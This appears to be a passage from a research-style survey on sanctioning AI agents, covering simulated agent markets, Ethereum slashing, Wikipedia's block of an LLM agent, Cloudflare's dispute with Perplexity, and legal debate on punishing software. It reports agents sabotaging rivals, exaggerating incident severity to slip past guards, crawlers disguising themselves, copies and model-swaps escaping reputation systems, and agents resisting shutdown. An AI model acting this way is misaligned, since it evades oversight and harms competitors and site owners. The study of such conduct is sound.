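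Saboteurs in the 18-agent market also found a way around prevention. The mediator guaranteed delivery, so they tried to undermine the trust agents need before they agree to trade. They sent messages that cited real trades from the public ledger but added invented motives, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. Honest agents could check the trades but not the motives. These messages, together with a flood of tempting but worthless offers, cut honest agents' earnings by 13%.

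Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, gives an example closer to office work. Two agents each have a security incident to resolve before a deadline, and both need the same escalation slot. Either agent can delay its rival by lowering the priority of the rival's incident. It has the technical permission to do this but not the authority. A guard using fixed rules and a guard using a language model each blocked every such attempt. Avoidable missed deadlines fell from 14 or 15 in every 40 episodes to at most 1. But an agent could still take the slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. Neither guard detected this, because each agent is allowed to rate its own incident.

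Prevention can also make honest agents less useful. *Guardrails Between Agents* cites CaMeL, a system that stops instructions hidden in documents from taking control of an agent. An agent completed 84% of its test tasks without any protection, 77% with CaMeL, and 67% with a stricter version of CaMeL. CoordX World avoided this problem by blocking only four tools that the researchers had designed as crimes. Its results therefore provide little evidence about blocking actions that are sometimes harmful and sometimes necessary, such as cancelling another team's job on a shared computer.

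For such actions, changing what an agent sees may have fewer drawbacks than blocking them. In another of Kanchi's simulations, two agents prepared competing software releases, and either could cancel the other's jobs. When the agents' list of suggested actions omitted cancelling the other's jobs, none of the three models tested did so, although the tool was still available. When the list included this option and its payoff, and the agents were competing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sabotaged its rival in all 52 episodes. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in all 100 of theirs, mostly because of the harm it would do.

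## Sanctions on software agents in use today

Ethereum, Wikipedia and Cloudflare sanction programs that outsiders write and run. Unlike the simulated towns and markets, these systems have no version without enforcement to compare against, so it is hard to tell how much difference the sanctions make. They do show what happens when the people running the programs can lose real money or access.

### Ethereum's penalty for contradictory messages

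Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement. Programs called validators maintain it, and whoever runs one deposits ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. The standard deposit is 32 ETH. In each twelve-second slot, one validator can propose a block of new transactions, and others vote on which version of the record is correct. Validators earn ether for this work. They are very simple agents, since the protocol dictates almost everything they do.

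Ethereum's documentation, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, lists three serious offences by validators: proposing two different blocks for one slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that "surrounds" another, which in effect changes history. In each case, the validator has signed messages that contradict each other. The network "slashes" the validator by destroying part of its deposit and expelling it.

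Being offline costs far less. A validator that misses a vote loses at most what the vote would have earned, and one that fails to propose a block goes unpaid for it. The penalty becomes serious only when so many validators are offline that the network can't settle on a final version of the record. If this lasts about 25 minutes, the network starts to drain the absent validators' deposits, and continues until they hold less than a third of the total and the others can settle the record without them. The network would therefore recover even if no absent operator responded to the threat.

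Every message carries the validator's digital signature, so two contradictory messages are enough to prove an offence. A validator that proposes a block includes them as evidence, the other validators' software checks them, and the penalty follows without a judge. Ye and Steinhardt's agents could get competitors removed with false reports, but a false report against a validator would require forging its signature. The signatures prove that somebody used the validator's key, but not who used it or why.

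Somebody still has to search for contradictions. Benjamin Edgington explains in eth2book.info's *Part 2* that the code includes a reward for whoever finds the evidence, but the network does not use it because a proposer could easily steal the report. The proposer receives the whole reward instead, which is now less than 0.01 ETH according to figures in Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. Volunteers do the searching, and one is enough for the whole network, so second-order free riding does little harm.

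### A penalty that grows with the number of offenders

A validator that breaks a rule on its own now loses about 0.06 ETH from a 32 ETH deposit, down from a little over 1 ETH. The initial penalty started at 0.25 ETH, and two upgrades raised it to 0.5 and then 1 ETH. The Pectra upgrade of 2025 cut it to 1/4096 of the deposit, or about 0.0078 ETH. Ethereum's documentation gives this figure, although its introduction also mentions the old maximum of 1 ETH. The validator then has to wait 36 days to leave, and the network penalises it as if it were absent throughout. Figment's *Beyond the Basics* puts this loss at about 0.05 ETH.

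Pectra also let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ETH. At the previous rate of 1/32, a validator of that size would have lost 64 ETH immediately for one mistake. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (mike and barnabé, 2023) had recommended an initial penalty that was fixed or grew more slowly than the deposit. Pectra kept the initial penalty proportional but cut the rate so that the largest validators lose 0.5 ETH.

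A second penalty follows on day 18. The network adds up the deposits of all validators that it slashed in the 18 days before and after the offender, and takes

3 × (slashed validators' deposits / all deposits) × the offender's own deposit

up to the whole deposit. The table shows the result in a network of one million validators with 32 ETH each. The last column adds the initial penalty and the 0.05 ETH for absence.

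| Validators slashed | Second penalty for each | Total loss for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 ETH | 0.06 ETH |
| 100 | 0.01 ETH | 0.07 ETH |
| 10,000 (1%) | 0.96 ETH | 1.02 ETH |
| 50,000 (5%) | 4.8 ETH | 4.86 ETH |
| One third | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

A version of the record becomes final when validators with two thirds of all deposits vote for it. Two conflicting versions can both become final only if validators with at least a third of all deposits vote for both. A successful attack on the record would therefore need a third of all deposits, and offenders who together hold that share lose their entire deposits.

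The rule makes no exception for accidents. If a bug in a popular program made a third of the network sign contradictory messages, the operators would lose their entire deposits, just as attackers would. The documentation describes this as an incentive to spread validators across different programs. The penalty depends on what other validators do in the same few weeks, whereas most graduated sanctions depend on the offender's own record. An operator can reduce the risk of a larger penalty mainly by avoiding popular software and hosting.

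Splitting a large deposit among several validators reduces the loss only if they are not all penalised together. Chorus One's *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade* calculates that a lone validator with 2,048 ETH would lose 0.5 ETH in the first penalty and 0.37 ETH in the second. It considers 64 small validators safer because they are unlikely to be misconfigured all at once. But if an operator copied all 64 keys to a second machine and ran both machines, the formulas would give the same combined loss as for the single large validator.

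### Most offenders made a mistake

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings from the start of the validator system to 15 May 2023, 230 for contradictory votes and 18 for contradictory proposals. The penalty came within ten slots (about two minutes) of the offence in 81% of cases.

Most slashings seem to have been accidents, although Ethereum's documentation describes these offences as very hard to commit by accident and a sign of malicious intent. According to eth2book.info, every slashing but one appears to have happened because an operator ran the same validator keys on two machines, perhaps to avoid downtime. Validator software normally avoids signing anything that contradicts its own earlier messages, but neither copy has a record of what the other has signed, so the two can contradict each other while each follows the rules. A few hours offline would have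 cost the operator very little, far less than being slashed.

The penalty for contradictory proposals was partly meant for such operators. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, wrote that it should discourage people from running a main and a backup machine at the same time. The prospect of a penalty can make operators more careful to avoid such mistakes. Edgington considered the old initial penalty too harsh, because so far it had only punished small operators for faulty set-ups, and argued for removing it entirely.

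The exception was a proposer that attacked a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks to validators. Under the deterrence condition, slashing at today's rates would deter a lone attacker of this kind only if the attack gained less than about 0.06 ETH plus whatever the validator would have earned by staying. The large penalties protect the network against mass attacks, and no incident in its early years was big enough to trigger even the smallest of them.

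### Wikipedia's approval of bots

On Wikipedia, people decide both whether a bot may operate and whether it has broken the rules. Wikipedia's bot policy holds bots to a high standard because they can edit far faster than people, receive less scrutiny for each edit, and can cause severe disruption if they malfunction or are misused. An operator needs approval for a specific task before the bot starts work. The Bot Approvals Group, a group of experienced volunteers approved by the community, oversees these approvals.

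Running a bot without approval, or outside the approved conditions, can lead to a block, which stops the account from editing. A bot that malfunctions and starts changing the wrong pages has left its approved task, so the rule covers it even if its operator did not intend the changes. A block also limits the damage while someone finds the fault.

Approval in advance works as a norm with a sanction attached, because an unapproved program can still edit Wikipedia through an ordinary account until somebody notices it. An LLM agent called TomWikiAssist did this in March 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), a technology executive ran the agent, which researched and wrote new articles by itself.

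ForkLog reports that a Wikipedia volunteer noticed the agent's account after it had published several articles, and contacted the agent. The agent immediately admitted that it was an AI, and another volunteer blocked it under the rule against unregistered bots. The agent then published blog posts criticising the editors. It wrote that it had cited verifiable sources and that the editors had questioned whether it was "real enough" to choose its own topics. According to Gizmodo, the agent had instructions to edit Wikipedia but picked the articles and made the changes without human approval.

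The violation was the missing approval, so the editors did not need to show that the articles were bad. The rule is easy to apply once someone knows that an account is a program, but a block is weak evidence about the quality of an agent's work.

One editor also tried prevention by posting a string of text that was supposed to stop any agent running on Anthropic's Claude models. The string did not stop the agent, which criticised it as an attempt to manipulate its responses.

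The weak point in sanctioning these agents is detecting them. Older bots often gave themselves away by the speed and number of their edits, but The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* points out that an AI agent can easily edit at a human pace, as this one did. Wikipedia was still developing its AI policy at the time, and editors disagreed about whether the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered such agents. A commenter quoted by ForkLog said the editors were lucky that this agent operated openly, since others have an interest in hiding what they are. If admitting to being an AI agent leads to a block, an operator who wants to keep editing has a reason to tell the agent to lie.

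Editors could look for suspicious writing instead, but they would risk blocking people who write like a language model. Nobody knows how many undisclosed agents edit Wikipedia, so the number blocked would be a poor measure of how many break the rule.

### Cloudflare's removal of Perplexity

Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, keeps a list of verified bots, which its default settings have historically let through. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires a bot to identify itself honestly, and Cloudflare has accused one program of hiding its identity. A bot must also not abuse its access, which includes obeying robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states which pages automatic programs may visit. A bot that breaches these requirements is removed from the list.

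In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity is an AI company that uses web pages to answer users' questions. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe the evidence in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Customers complained that Perplexity could still get their content after they had barred it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for it.

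Cloudflare then bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all crawlers from them, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers described the content in detail. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, with changing internet addresses. It counted 3 to 6 million of these disguised requests a day, and 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler stopped both after reading robots.txt and when it was shown a block page.

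Perplexity denied the accusation. CyberScoop's *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers* reports that a spokesperson first said the screenshots showed no access to content and the bot in question "isn't even ours". The company later said that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a service that runs web browsers for other companies' software. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. That would be at most 1.5% of the disguised traffic.

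Perplexity could be right about the number of requests and still have broken the rule, because the test with the new domains does not depend on that number. Cloudflare says it identified the crawler using machine learning and network signals, but does not give enough detail for outsiders to check the match. The daily figures are therefore weaker evidence than Perplexity's detailed answers about pages that no search engine had indexed.

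Perplexity also objected to the rule itself, arguing that fetching a page to answer a user's question differs from crawling millions of pages to build a database. Cloudflare's test involved the first kind of access, because Perplexity was answering questions that Cloudflare had asked. But the customers had also blocked Perplexity-User, one of the two declared crawlers, and a program posing as a person's browser misrepresents itself, whatever its purpose.

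Cloudflare wrote the rule, collected the evidence, judged the case and applied the sanction. It also sells protection against bots, and Perplexity, a Cloudflare customer, accused it of staging the affair for publicity. Cloudflare's commercial interest does not make its finding wrong, but Perplexity's users and competitors largely have to trust Cloudflare, whereas Ethereum's validators can check the evidence for a penalty themselves.

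The removal affected only Perplexity's declared crawlers, because the disguised program had never been on the list. Cloudflare added a separate rule to block that program. When the block worked, Perplexity's answers became less specific. The threat of losing Verified status deters a company from disguising its crawler only if the status is worth more than the content a disguised crawler can get. As more sites refuse the company's declared crawler, the status loses value and the company gains more from disguise.

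### What has happened since the removal

Cloudflare does not appear to have put Perplexity back on its list of Verified bots. Its documentation gives Perplexity-User as an example in an old category of bots, but this does not show that the crawler is Verified again. In October 2026, Cloudflare announced a more gradual sanction in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, reports that Cloudflare now monitors whether Verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them they are sending too many requests.

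Bots that repeatedly ignore these signals will fall to a lower "trust band". Cloudflare plans to publish the bands and later let customers choose how low a bot may fall before they treat its traffic differently, but it has set no date. Because the bands depend on repeated behaviour, a single monitoring error should do less harm. The bands will still not reflect a disguised crawler's violations unless Cloudflare can link the crawler to a Verified bot.

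Signatures could settle part of the dispute over whose traffic it was. In Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, BrowserBase's chief executive backed Web Bot Auth, a way for bots to sign their requests. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Browserbase Verified* now labels the service an intermediary, meaning its customers can control what it does. A signature would show that a request came from BrowserBase but not which customer was behind it. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about that customer.

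Lack of identification was also at issue in a separate dispute. Amazon had told Perplexity not to let the shopping assistant in its Comet browser use Amazon's store. The assistant used the store anyway and did not disclose that it was an AI agent. Disclosure would have allowed Amazon to block it. A court banned this use in March 2026, but the ban was on hold during the appeal. In August, the appeals court lifted the ban in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026) because the user, rather than Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers.

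Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the ruling is preliminary, covers only anti-hacking laws and leaves open claims based on a site's terms of service. If an agent ignores a platform's rules, the platform may therefore lose in court under those laws and still be free to block the agent on its own. The ruling also does not decide whether Cloudflare was right about the crawler.

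### What the records can show

A low number of sanctions can mean that the threat deters violations, that the participants would have complied anyway, or that the monitor misses most violations. All three probably play some part in these systems. Missed violations seem to matter least on Ethereum, where anyone who sees both messages has proof, but the two-minute detection time covers only the offences that somebody found. On Wikipedia, hidden agents could easily outnumber the ones editors block.

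It is also plausible that some agents would comply without the threat of sanctions. A single copy of Ethereum's validator software signs contradictory messages only if it has a bug, whatever the penalty. OpenAI's crawler faced the same rule and the same possible removal as Perplexity's, so we cannot tell from its good behaviour in Cloudflare's test what effect the sanction had. OpenAI may have cared about its reputation or intended to respect robots.txt all along.

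Comparing slashing rates before and after a change in penalties can partly substitute for a comparison group. Pectra cut the cost of an isolated offence on Ethereum by about 95%. If fear of losing 1 ETH had kept operators careful, slashings per validator, which are easy to count from the public record, should have risen afterwards. But operators have also gained experience, software has changed, and Pectra encouraged large operators to merge their validators, so even a clear rise or fall could have several causes.

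Cloudflare's data would be harder to interpret. Corral and colleagues expected the crawler's behaviour to change once they published their findings. A later drop in disguised requests could mean that the operator had started to comply or had found a better disguise.

Cloudflare could get better evidence by introducing trust bands as an experiment. It could randomly choose half of a group of willing websites, tell bot operators that low-band bots will lose access to those sites, and compare how often bots ignore robots.txt on the two halves. The test domains that Cloudflare used against Perplexity could help catch disguised crawlers in both halves.

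## Legal and philosophical arguments on whether software can be punished

When Ethereum slashes a validator, the network destroys ether that belongs to whoever deposited it, and when Wikipedia blocks a bot, its operator loses a project. A person bears the loss in both cases, and it is not obvious that anyone has punished the program. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents cannot be punished the way humans are, and finds it unclear what punishment would mean for something without a body. Whether software can be punished depends largely on the purpose of the punishment.

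### What punishment is for

People punish one another to deter offences, to incapacitate or reform the offender, to express blame, and to give victims what they are owed. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply most of these purposes to AI systems in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*.

Disabling is the simplest part of punishment to apply to software. A platform can cancel an agent's access, or a host can stop the process, and either works regardless of what the agent values or understands. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that people may become unable to disable agents more capable than themselves. For today's agents, the bigger obstacle is that a copy can keep operating after the original is disabled.

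Reform may be easier with software than with people. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions or retrain its model, then test the agent before restarting it. Leibo and colleagues describe a sanction as corrective feedback of this kind. The correction has to reach the right part of the agent, though, and an agent may combine one company's base model with another's fine-tuning and a third's data. An operator would make the same repair to an agent that had merely malfunctioned, so the repair is arguably maintenance rather than punishment.

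Blame is more contested. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) quotes Trystan Goetze, who describes blame without a responsible subject as "merely shouting into the void". Ungless and colleagues answer that other people can hear the shouting, and that people who condemn an AI system show developers what standards the public expects of it. An LLM agent can read the condemnation too, but Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that trustworthy agency requires an agent not only to behave correctly but also to act intentionally, and to understand and take account of the norms that govern it.

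Giving victims their due could mean making the offender suffer in proportion to the offence, but nobody has established that current software can suffer. It could also mean restoring what the victim lost, which a payment from the operator does as well as punishing the software.

The remaining purpose is deterrence, which most of the schemes and experiments so far have relied on. Deterrence requires an agent that prefers to avoid the sanction.

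### Whether an agent has anything to fear

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that punishment can deter software. Fines deter people because people want money, and prison deters them because they want to be free. AI agents do not value money, freedom or reputation by default, so it is unclear how the threat of losing them could deter an agent. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

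Kolt adds that much of the harm comes from incompetence rather than disloyalty. If a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy because the situation is unfamiliar, a penalty will not give it the competence it lacks.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reply that deterrence does not need human desires. An agent that pursues a goal already adapts to obstacles. If a software library is missing, it looks for another, and if the local hardware is slow, it moves the work to the cloud. They argue that a legal penalty works the same way, as long as it interferes with the agent's goal and the agent finds out about it. They note that even *E. coli* bacteria change course to avoid toxins, and they claim only this kind of responsiveness for AI agents.

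On this view, money matters to an agent as a means of finishing its task. Suppose an agent has a budget of $100 and needs $60 of computing time to finish. A fine of $30 leaves it with $70, which is enough, so it has no reason to avoid the fine. A fine of $50 would leave it with too little to finish. People mind losing $30 even when they can afford it, but an agent whose only goal is to finish its task may not.

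The experiments offer some support to both sides. Garra's sellers lowered their prices when hidden deductions reduced the profit they were pursuing, and Köster's agents learned to avoid berries that lost them points. Opus 5 ignored refund requests partly because there was no clear penalty, which suggests that it was weighing penalties. The persistent offender in CoordX World, whose profile called for conflict, supports the other side. *Guardrails Between Agents* concludes that deterrence may depend more on the goals in an agent's instructions than on what happens to it.

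That offender does not refute Arbel and colleagues' argument, because being reported did not obstruct its goal of creating conflict. But the argument is too easy to defend if one can say after every failure that the sanction missed the agent's real goal. The argument is useful to a designer only if it helps predict which sanctions will work, which requires knowing the agent's goal. Arbel and colleagues themselves describe an agent's goals as a mixture of training, system instructions, user requests and circumstances that no human fully knows.

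*Superintelligence and Law* considers an alternative to deterrence from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that people in a working legal system use its rules to judge their own conduct, and not only to calculate the risk of a penalty. An agent that treated rules this way would comply even when nobody was watching. It might also respect a rule's purpose, whereas an agent that weighs penalties would look for loopholes, as the simulated company in Wang and colleagues' experiment did. It is unclear whether anyone can build such an agent, or how to tell it apart from one that has learned to look compliant.

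### Agents without memory

A sanction can change an agent's behaviour if the agent learns from being penalised or is warned of the penalty in advance. An agent that starts every session afresh cannot learn from a past penalty because it has no record of it, but it can still heed a warning in its instructions. In the study by Masumori and Ikegami, agents avoided a lethal zone that they knew about only from the prompt.

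Other parts of the system can also keep a record of an agent's past penalties for it. In *Institutional AI*, the regulator's notices listed each firm's penalties so far. But an operator controls what its agent reads and could leave the notices out, so a platform that depends on them would have to deliver them itself each time the agent connects.

The session that reads such a notice is not the one that committed the violation. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks punishment must fall on whoever deserves it. The mismatch does not matter for deterrence, as long as the current session has a goal that further penalties would obstruct.

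An agent that will stop running before the penalty arrives is harder to deter, like a player in the last round of a repeated game. Taking a deposit does not deter the agent if the operator loses the money only after the agent has finished its task and shut down. The sanction must then either take effect during the task or deter the operator instead.

### Copies and new names

Banning a person works partly because that person has one body and one face. Leibo and colleagues call this "identity friction" and point out that software has almost none. A banned agent may be able to copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company start another to escape its debts.

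It can also be unclear which program to punish. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and brings in programs from other companies, and together they break into a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the programs no longer exist.

Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain what deterrence requires here. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to tell the twins apart. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's offences while Betty carries on, and only punishing both will deter them. Copies of an agent that share a goal resemble the twins in the second case, because suspending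 one copy does little to hinder that goal if another can finish the job.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice between keeping a good name and cheating under it. In simplified form, an agent stays honest if

gain from cheating ≤ future profit lost + cost of starting again + any deposit forfeited

Suppose an agent's reputation will bring it profits worth 100. If it can cheat, pay 5 for a new identity and soon earn profits worth 80 under that name, cheating costs it 25. If customers distrust newcomers and the new identity is worth 30, cheating costs it 75. If the agent also had to forfeit a deposit of 40 for cheating, the cost in the first case would rise from 25 to 65.

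Gatta and colleagues point to two complications. A better reputation attracts more business, which gives the agent more to steal as well as more to lose. Deposits make honest work more expensive, because honest agents must tie up money too.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that agents can escape reputation systems if they are cloned or "model-swapped", meaning that the name stays the same but the program changes. An operator could build up a good record with a careful model and then replace the model with a cheaper or less scrupulous one. The paper proposes an identity that includes fingerprints of the agent's algorithm and behaviour, so that others could detect the change. Ordinary updates would presumably alter the fingerprints too, so somebody would have to decide when an updated agent should keep its old record.

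Leibo and colleagues propose restoring the missing friction with a registrar that would verify the operator's identity, record the agent's code and perhaps hold a deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules. If an operator already had a sanctioned agent, its new agents could start on probation. The companies that provide large language models would refuse to run agents that lacked valid credentials or appeared on a list of offenders. The proposal places this check on model providers because few companies can afford to train such models, while almost anyone can create an agent.

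Another of their designs allows an agent to operate only as part of a network of supervisors and colleagues. If the agent causes harm, its supervisor may lose some capacity, its colleagues may go on probation, and later agents from the same source may face extra checks. This approach suits copies that share a goal, because all of them lose something, but it also penalises agents that had no part in the violation.

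The gatekeepers cannot stop an agent that runs on a freely downloadable model. Arbel and colleagues cite a public version of an OpenAI model from which others have removed most of the safeguards. Platforms and banks could still refuse to deal with such an agent if it were unregistered. Arbel and colleagues think the law will have to require this, because some businesses prefer not to ask about registration, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials.

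Systems that treat people and agents differently create another loophole. If a credential proves that its holder is human, poor people might sell theirs to agents. Leibo and colleagues therefore want identities that nobody can transfer.

### Giving agents something to lose

Some legal scholars would make agents easier to deter by letting them own property. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that an AI system has nothing to lose unless it owns property, which would let fines deter it as they deter companies. With Arbel, they have since proposed the "A-corp", a registered company that AI agents run and identifiable people own. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, which could, for example, limit an agent to contracts of up to $10,000. Agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so those running an A-corp would have reason to avoid having to pay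 damages and to keep badly behaved agents away from its assets.

Kolt warns that programming agents to value their own money or freedom could backfire. An agent that cares about its own money has a reason to put its interests before those of the person it works for. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, objects that programming agents this way would produce the same conflicts of interest that agency law exists to deal with. An agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down, which may be the only remedy left if others fail.

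Arbel and colleagues answer that capable agents with bad goals will seek resources regardless of the law. If agents hold resources through registered companies, the state can see and confiscate those resources. This reply is good if agents already want money and power for their own purposes, but weaker if they don't, because the reform might then create the motive it is meant to control.

Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that US law could require an off-switch even for future AI systems that it recognised as persons with rights. They do not propose rights for current systems. They distinguish deleting a system from suspending it with its model and current state saved, and compare suspension to quarantine or pretrial detention. The state can already dissolve a corporation, so an A-corp would pose no such legal problem.

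A legal power to suspend an agent does not make the agent accept suspension. An agent that must finish a job by Friday loses the chance to do so if it is switched off until Monday, even though it has not been deleted. Alexander and Simon expect systems with rights to cooperate more readily, but this is only a prediction.

An operator might avoid part of the conflict by giving an agent a budget for a single task, from which the platform deducts fines, and taking back whatever is left at the end. The agent would have a reason to avoid fines during the task but no savings of its own to protect. It could still resist being stopped before it finished.

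Making sanctions hurt also raises a moral objection. Ungless and colleagues report the concern that deterrence would require programming agents to be averse to punishment, which might create artificial suffering. An agent that merely counts a fine as a cost, as Arbel and colleagues describe, would not obviously raise that problem.

### The agent, the operator or both

Current law holds people responsible for what software does. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), AI systems count as property, have no duties, and therefore bear no direct liability. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They propose registering agents as legal objects tied to identified people or companies, without making the agents legal persons. *Toward Web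 4.0* (2026) reports that the EU has withdrawn its proposal for "electronic personhood".

Sanctioning the operator avoids the objections about motive and memory. Operators want money, remember fines and can change the agent's code. In the CoordX experiment with a dishonest host, the operator cheated, so punishing its agents would have punished the wrong party.

Arbel and colleagues nevertheless consider operator liability insufficient. They compare it to a legal system that holds Walmart, but not the employee, liable for an employee's murderous rampage. The employer often cannot foresee such an act, while the employee can prevent it by not committing it. The comparison is imperfect, because Walmart cannot inspect and rewrite an employee's mind, and because prison deters employees for the same reasons that Kolt thinks do not apply to software. Still, watching every decision would defeat the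 purpose of delegating to an agent.

Sometimes the operator cannot be sanctioned, for example because it is bankrupt, abroad or unknown. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They point to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner does not appear. A court could likewise seize an agent's funds to compensate victims, or stop its software to prevent further harm. These measures work whether or not the agent cares about being punished.

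Roman law combined both kinds of liability. A slave owner could give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, to do business with. An owner who had ordered a transaction was liable for all of it, but for other business within the fund's scope, creditors could claim only up to the fund's value. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium" of registered capital or insurance for each agent.

The cap on liability is the risky part. If an agent with a fund of $10,000 causes $1 million in damage, its victims recover 1%, and the operator has little reason to prevent the other $990,000 in damage. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) accepts that AI systems could have corporate structures, but only if any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules for other companies. It would also help to require a larger minimum fund for agents that could do more harm.

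### The public desire to punish AI

Ungless and colleagues describe studies by Gabriel Lima and co-workers in which participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and wanted to punish them. The participants saw the purpose of punishment as reform, and doubted that it would deter the systems or achieve retribution. They were also mostly unwilling to grant the systems assets or independence, which Lima and co-workers consider necessary for punishment.

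In a 2004 experiment, a computer program divided money unfairly, and people gave up some of their own reward so that it would receive less. They later acknowledged that money meant nothing to the program. Anger at unfairness seems to lead people to punish even when the target cannot feel the loss.

The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied when somebody else is punished instead of the apparent cause of their suffering. Ungless and colleagues fear a "satisfaction gap" if courts punish only developers. Deleting the program might not close this gap, because people do not necessarily see switching a machine off as harming it. There is too little research to say which sanctions would satisfy victims.

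Punishing the agent could also protect those responsible for it. Joanna Bryson and co-workers warn that companies might assign their obligations to AI systems whose punishment would achieve nothing. In the studies that Ungless and colleagues review, people typically blamed AI less than humans for the same act, but they did blame it. Whether this leads them to blame its makers less is an open question. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, who think the drawbacks of punishing AI are too great, would instead make a designated person responsible for each system's crimes. A norm set that also sanctions agents could specify that an agent's penalty never reduces what its operator owes, so that operators can't use agents as a shield.

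## What a set of norms must provide for sanctions to be fair

When a judge penalises an agent or its operator, somebody loses money or access. Criminal law has an old safeguard for people facing such penalties, the principle of no punishment without prior law. In its modern European form, the law must exist before the act, be in writing, and define the offence and the penalty clearly. Judges may not stretch it to cover acts that merely resemble the offence. In 1885, the English jurist A. V. Dicey similarly demanded that the state make nobody suffer "except for a distinct breach of law" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, 2016).

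Operators object to unfair treatment of their agents, even if the agents themselves do not, and honest operators can take their agents elsewhere. Unfair sanctions also deter poorly, because an agent that expects the same fine whether or not it complies gains nothing by complying.

In 1964 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight conditions for governing people by rules. The table applies them to software agents.

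| Condition | For software agents | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| General | The norm covers a class of agents | A platform can write a norm to get rid of one competitor |
| Public | Agents can look up the norm in a form they can read | An agent first learns of the norm from the fine |
| Not retroactive | The judge applies the version in force when the agent acted | A seller pays for a price that broke no norm at the time |
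| Clear | Different judges reach the same verdict on the same record | The verdict depends on which judge gets the case |
| Free of conflict | No norm requires what another forbids | The agent commits a violation whatever it does |
| Possible to obey | Every admitted agent is able to comply | The norm shuts out weaker agents |
| Stable | Norms change more slowly than agents finish their tasks | An agent complies when it starts a job and is in violation by the end |
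| Applied as written | The judge enforces the published text | Reading the norms does not help an agent avoid sanctions |

Fuller distinguished general rules from managerial direction, and did not think general rules suited every task. A company that runs all the agents in a warehouse can instruct and correct them directly. The conditions matter most where agents belong to different operators, none of whom can overrule the platform.

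A norm can meet all eight conditions and still be bad. The vending machines' price floor, for example, could have met them all, and customers would still have overpaid. Fuller believed that rulers hesitate to write cruelty into public law, but his critics cite American slave law and apartheid as counterexamples.

### Publication, timing and clarity

A secret norm can still change agents' behaviour, as when Garra's sellers lowered their prices under a fine nobody had told them about. The argument for publishing norms is that an operator cannot plan for a norm it has never seen, or contest a deduction it cannot trace to a norm.

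*Deliberative Curation*, Steven Johnson's design for shared knowledge bases, lets agents and operators look up the rules and their own sanction status, so it does not accept ignorance as an excuse. This is reasonable only if an agent can find the relevant norm before it acts. An LLM agent can't consider ten thousand norms at once, so a platform should let it ask which ones apply to the action it is about to take.

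Some norms are hard to publish. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* calls a norm implicit if people agree on examples but cannot state the standard in words, such as how close to stand in conversation. For a sales agent, such a norm might be how many messages amount to pestering. A platform can set a limit of three a day, which is somewhat arbitrary but easy to obey. If it prefers to keep the norm vague, a first violation should bring only a warning, since the agent could not have known exactly how many messages were allowed.

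Suppose the minimum price for a product rises from $2.00 to $2.15 on Tuesday. A judge who reviews Monday's sales on Wednesday has to apply the $2.00 minimum. Blycha and colleagues therefore want legal records to show both the date on which a provision applied to an act and the version in force when the system evaluated it. The log in the Cournot experiment, which stored a fingerprint of the rulebook with each fine, met part of this requirement.

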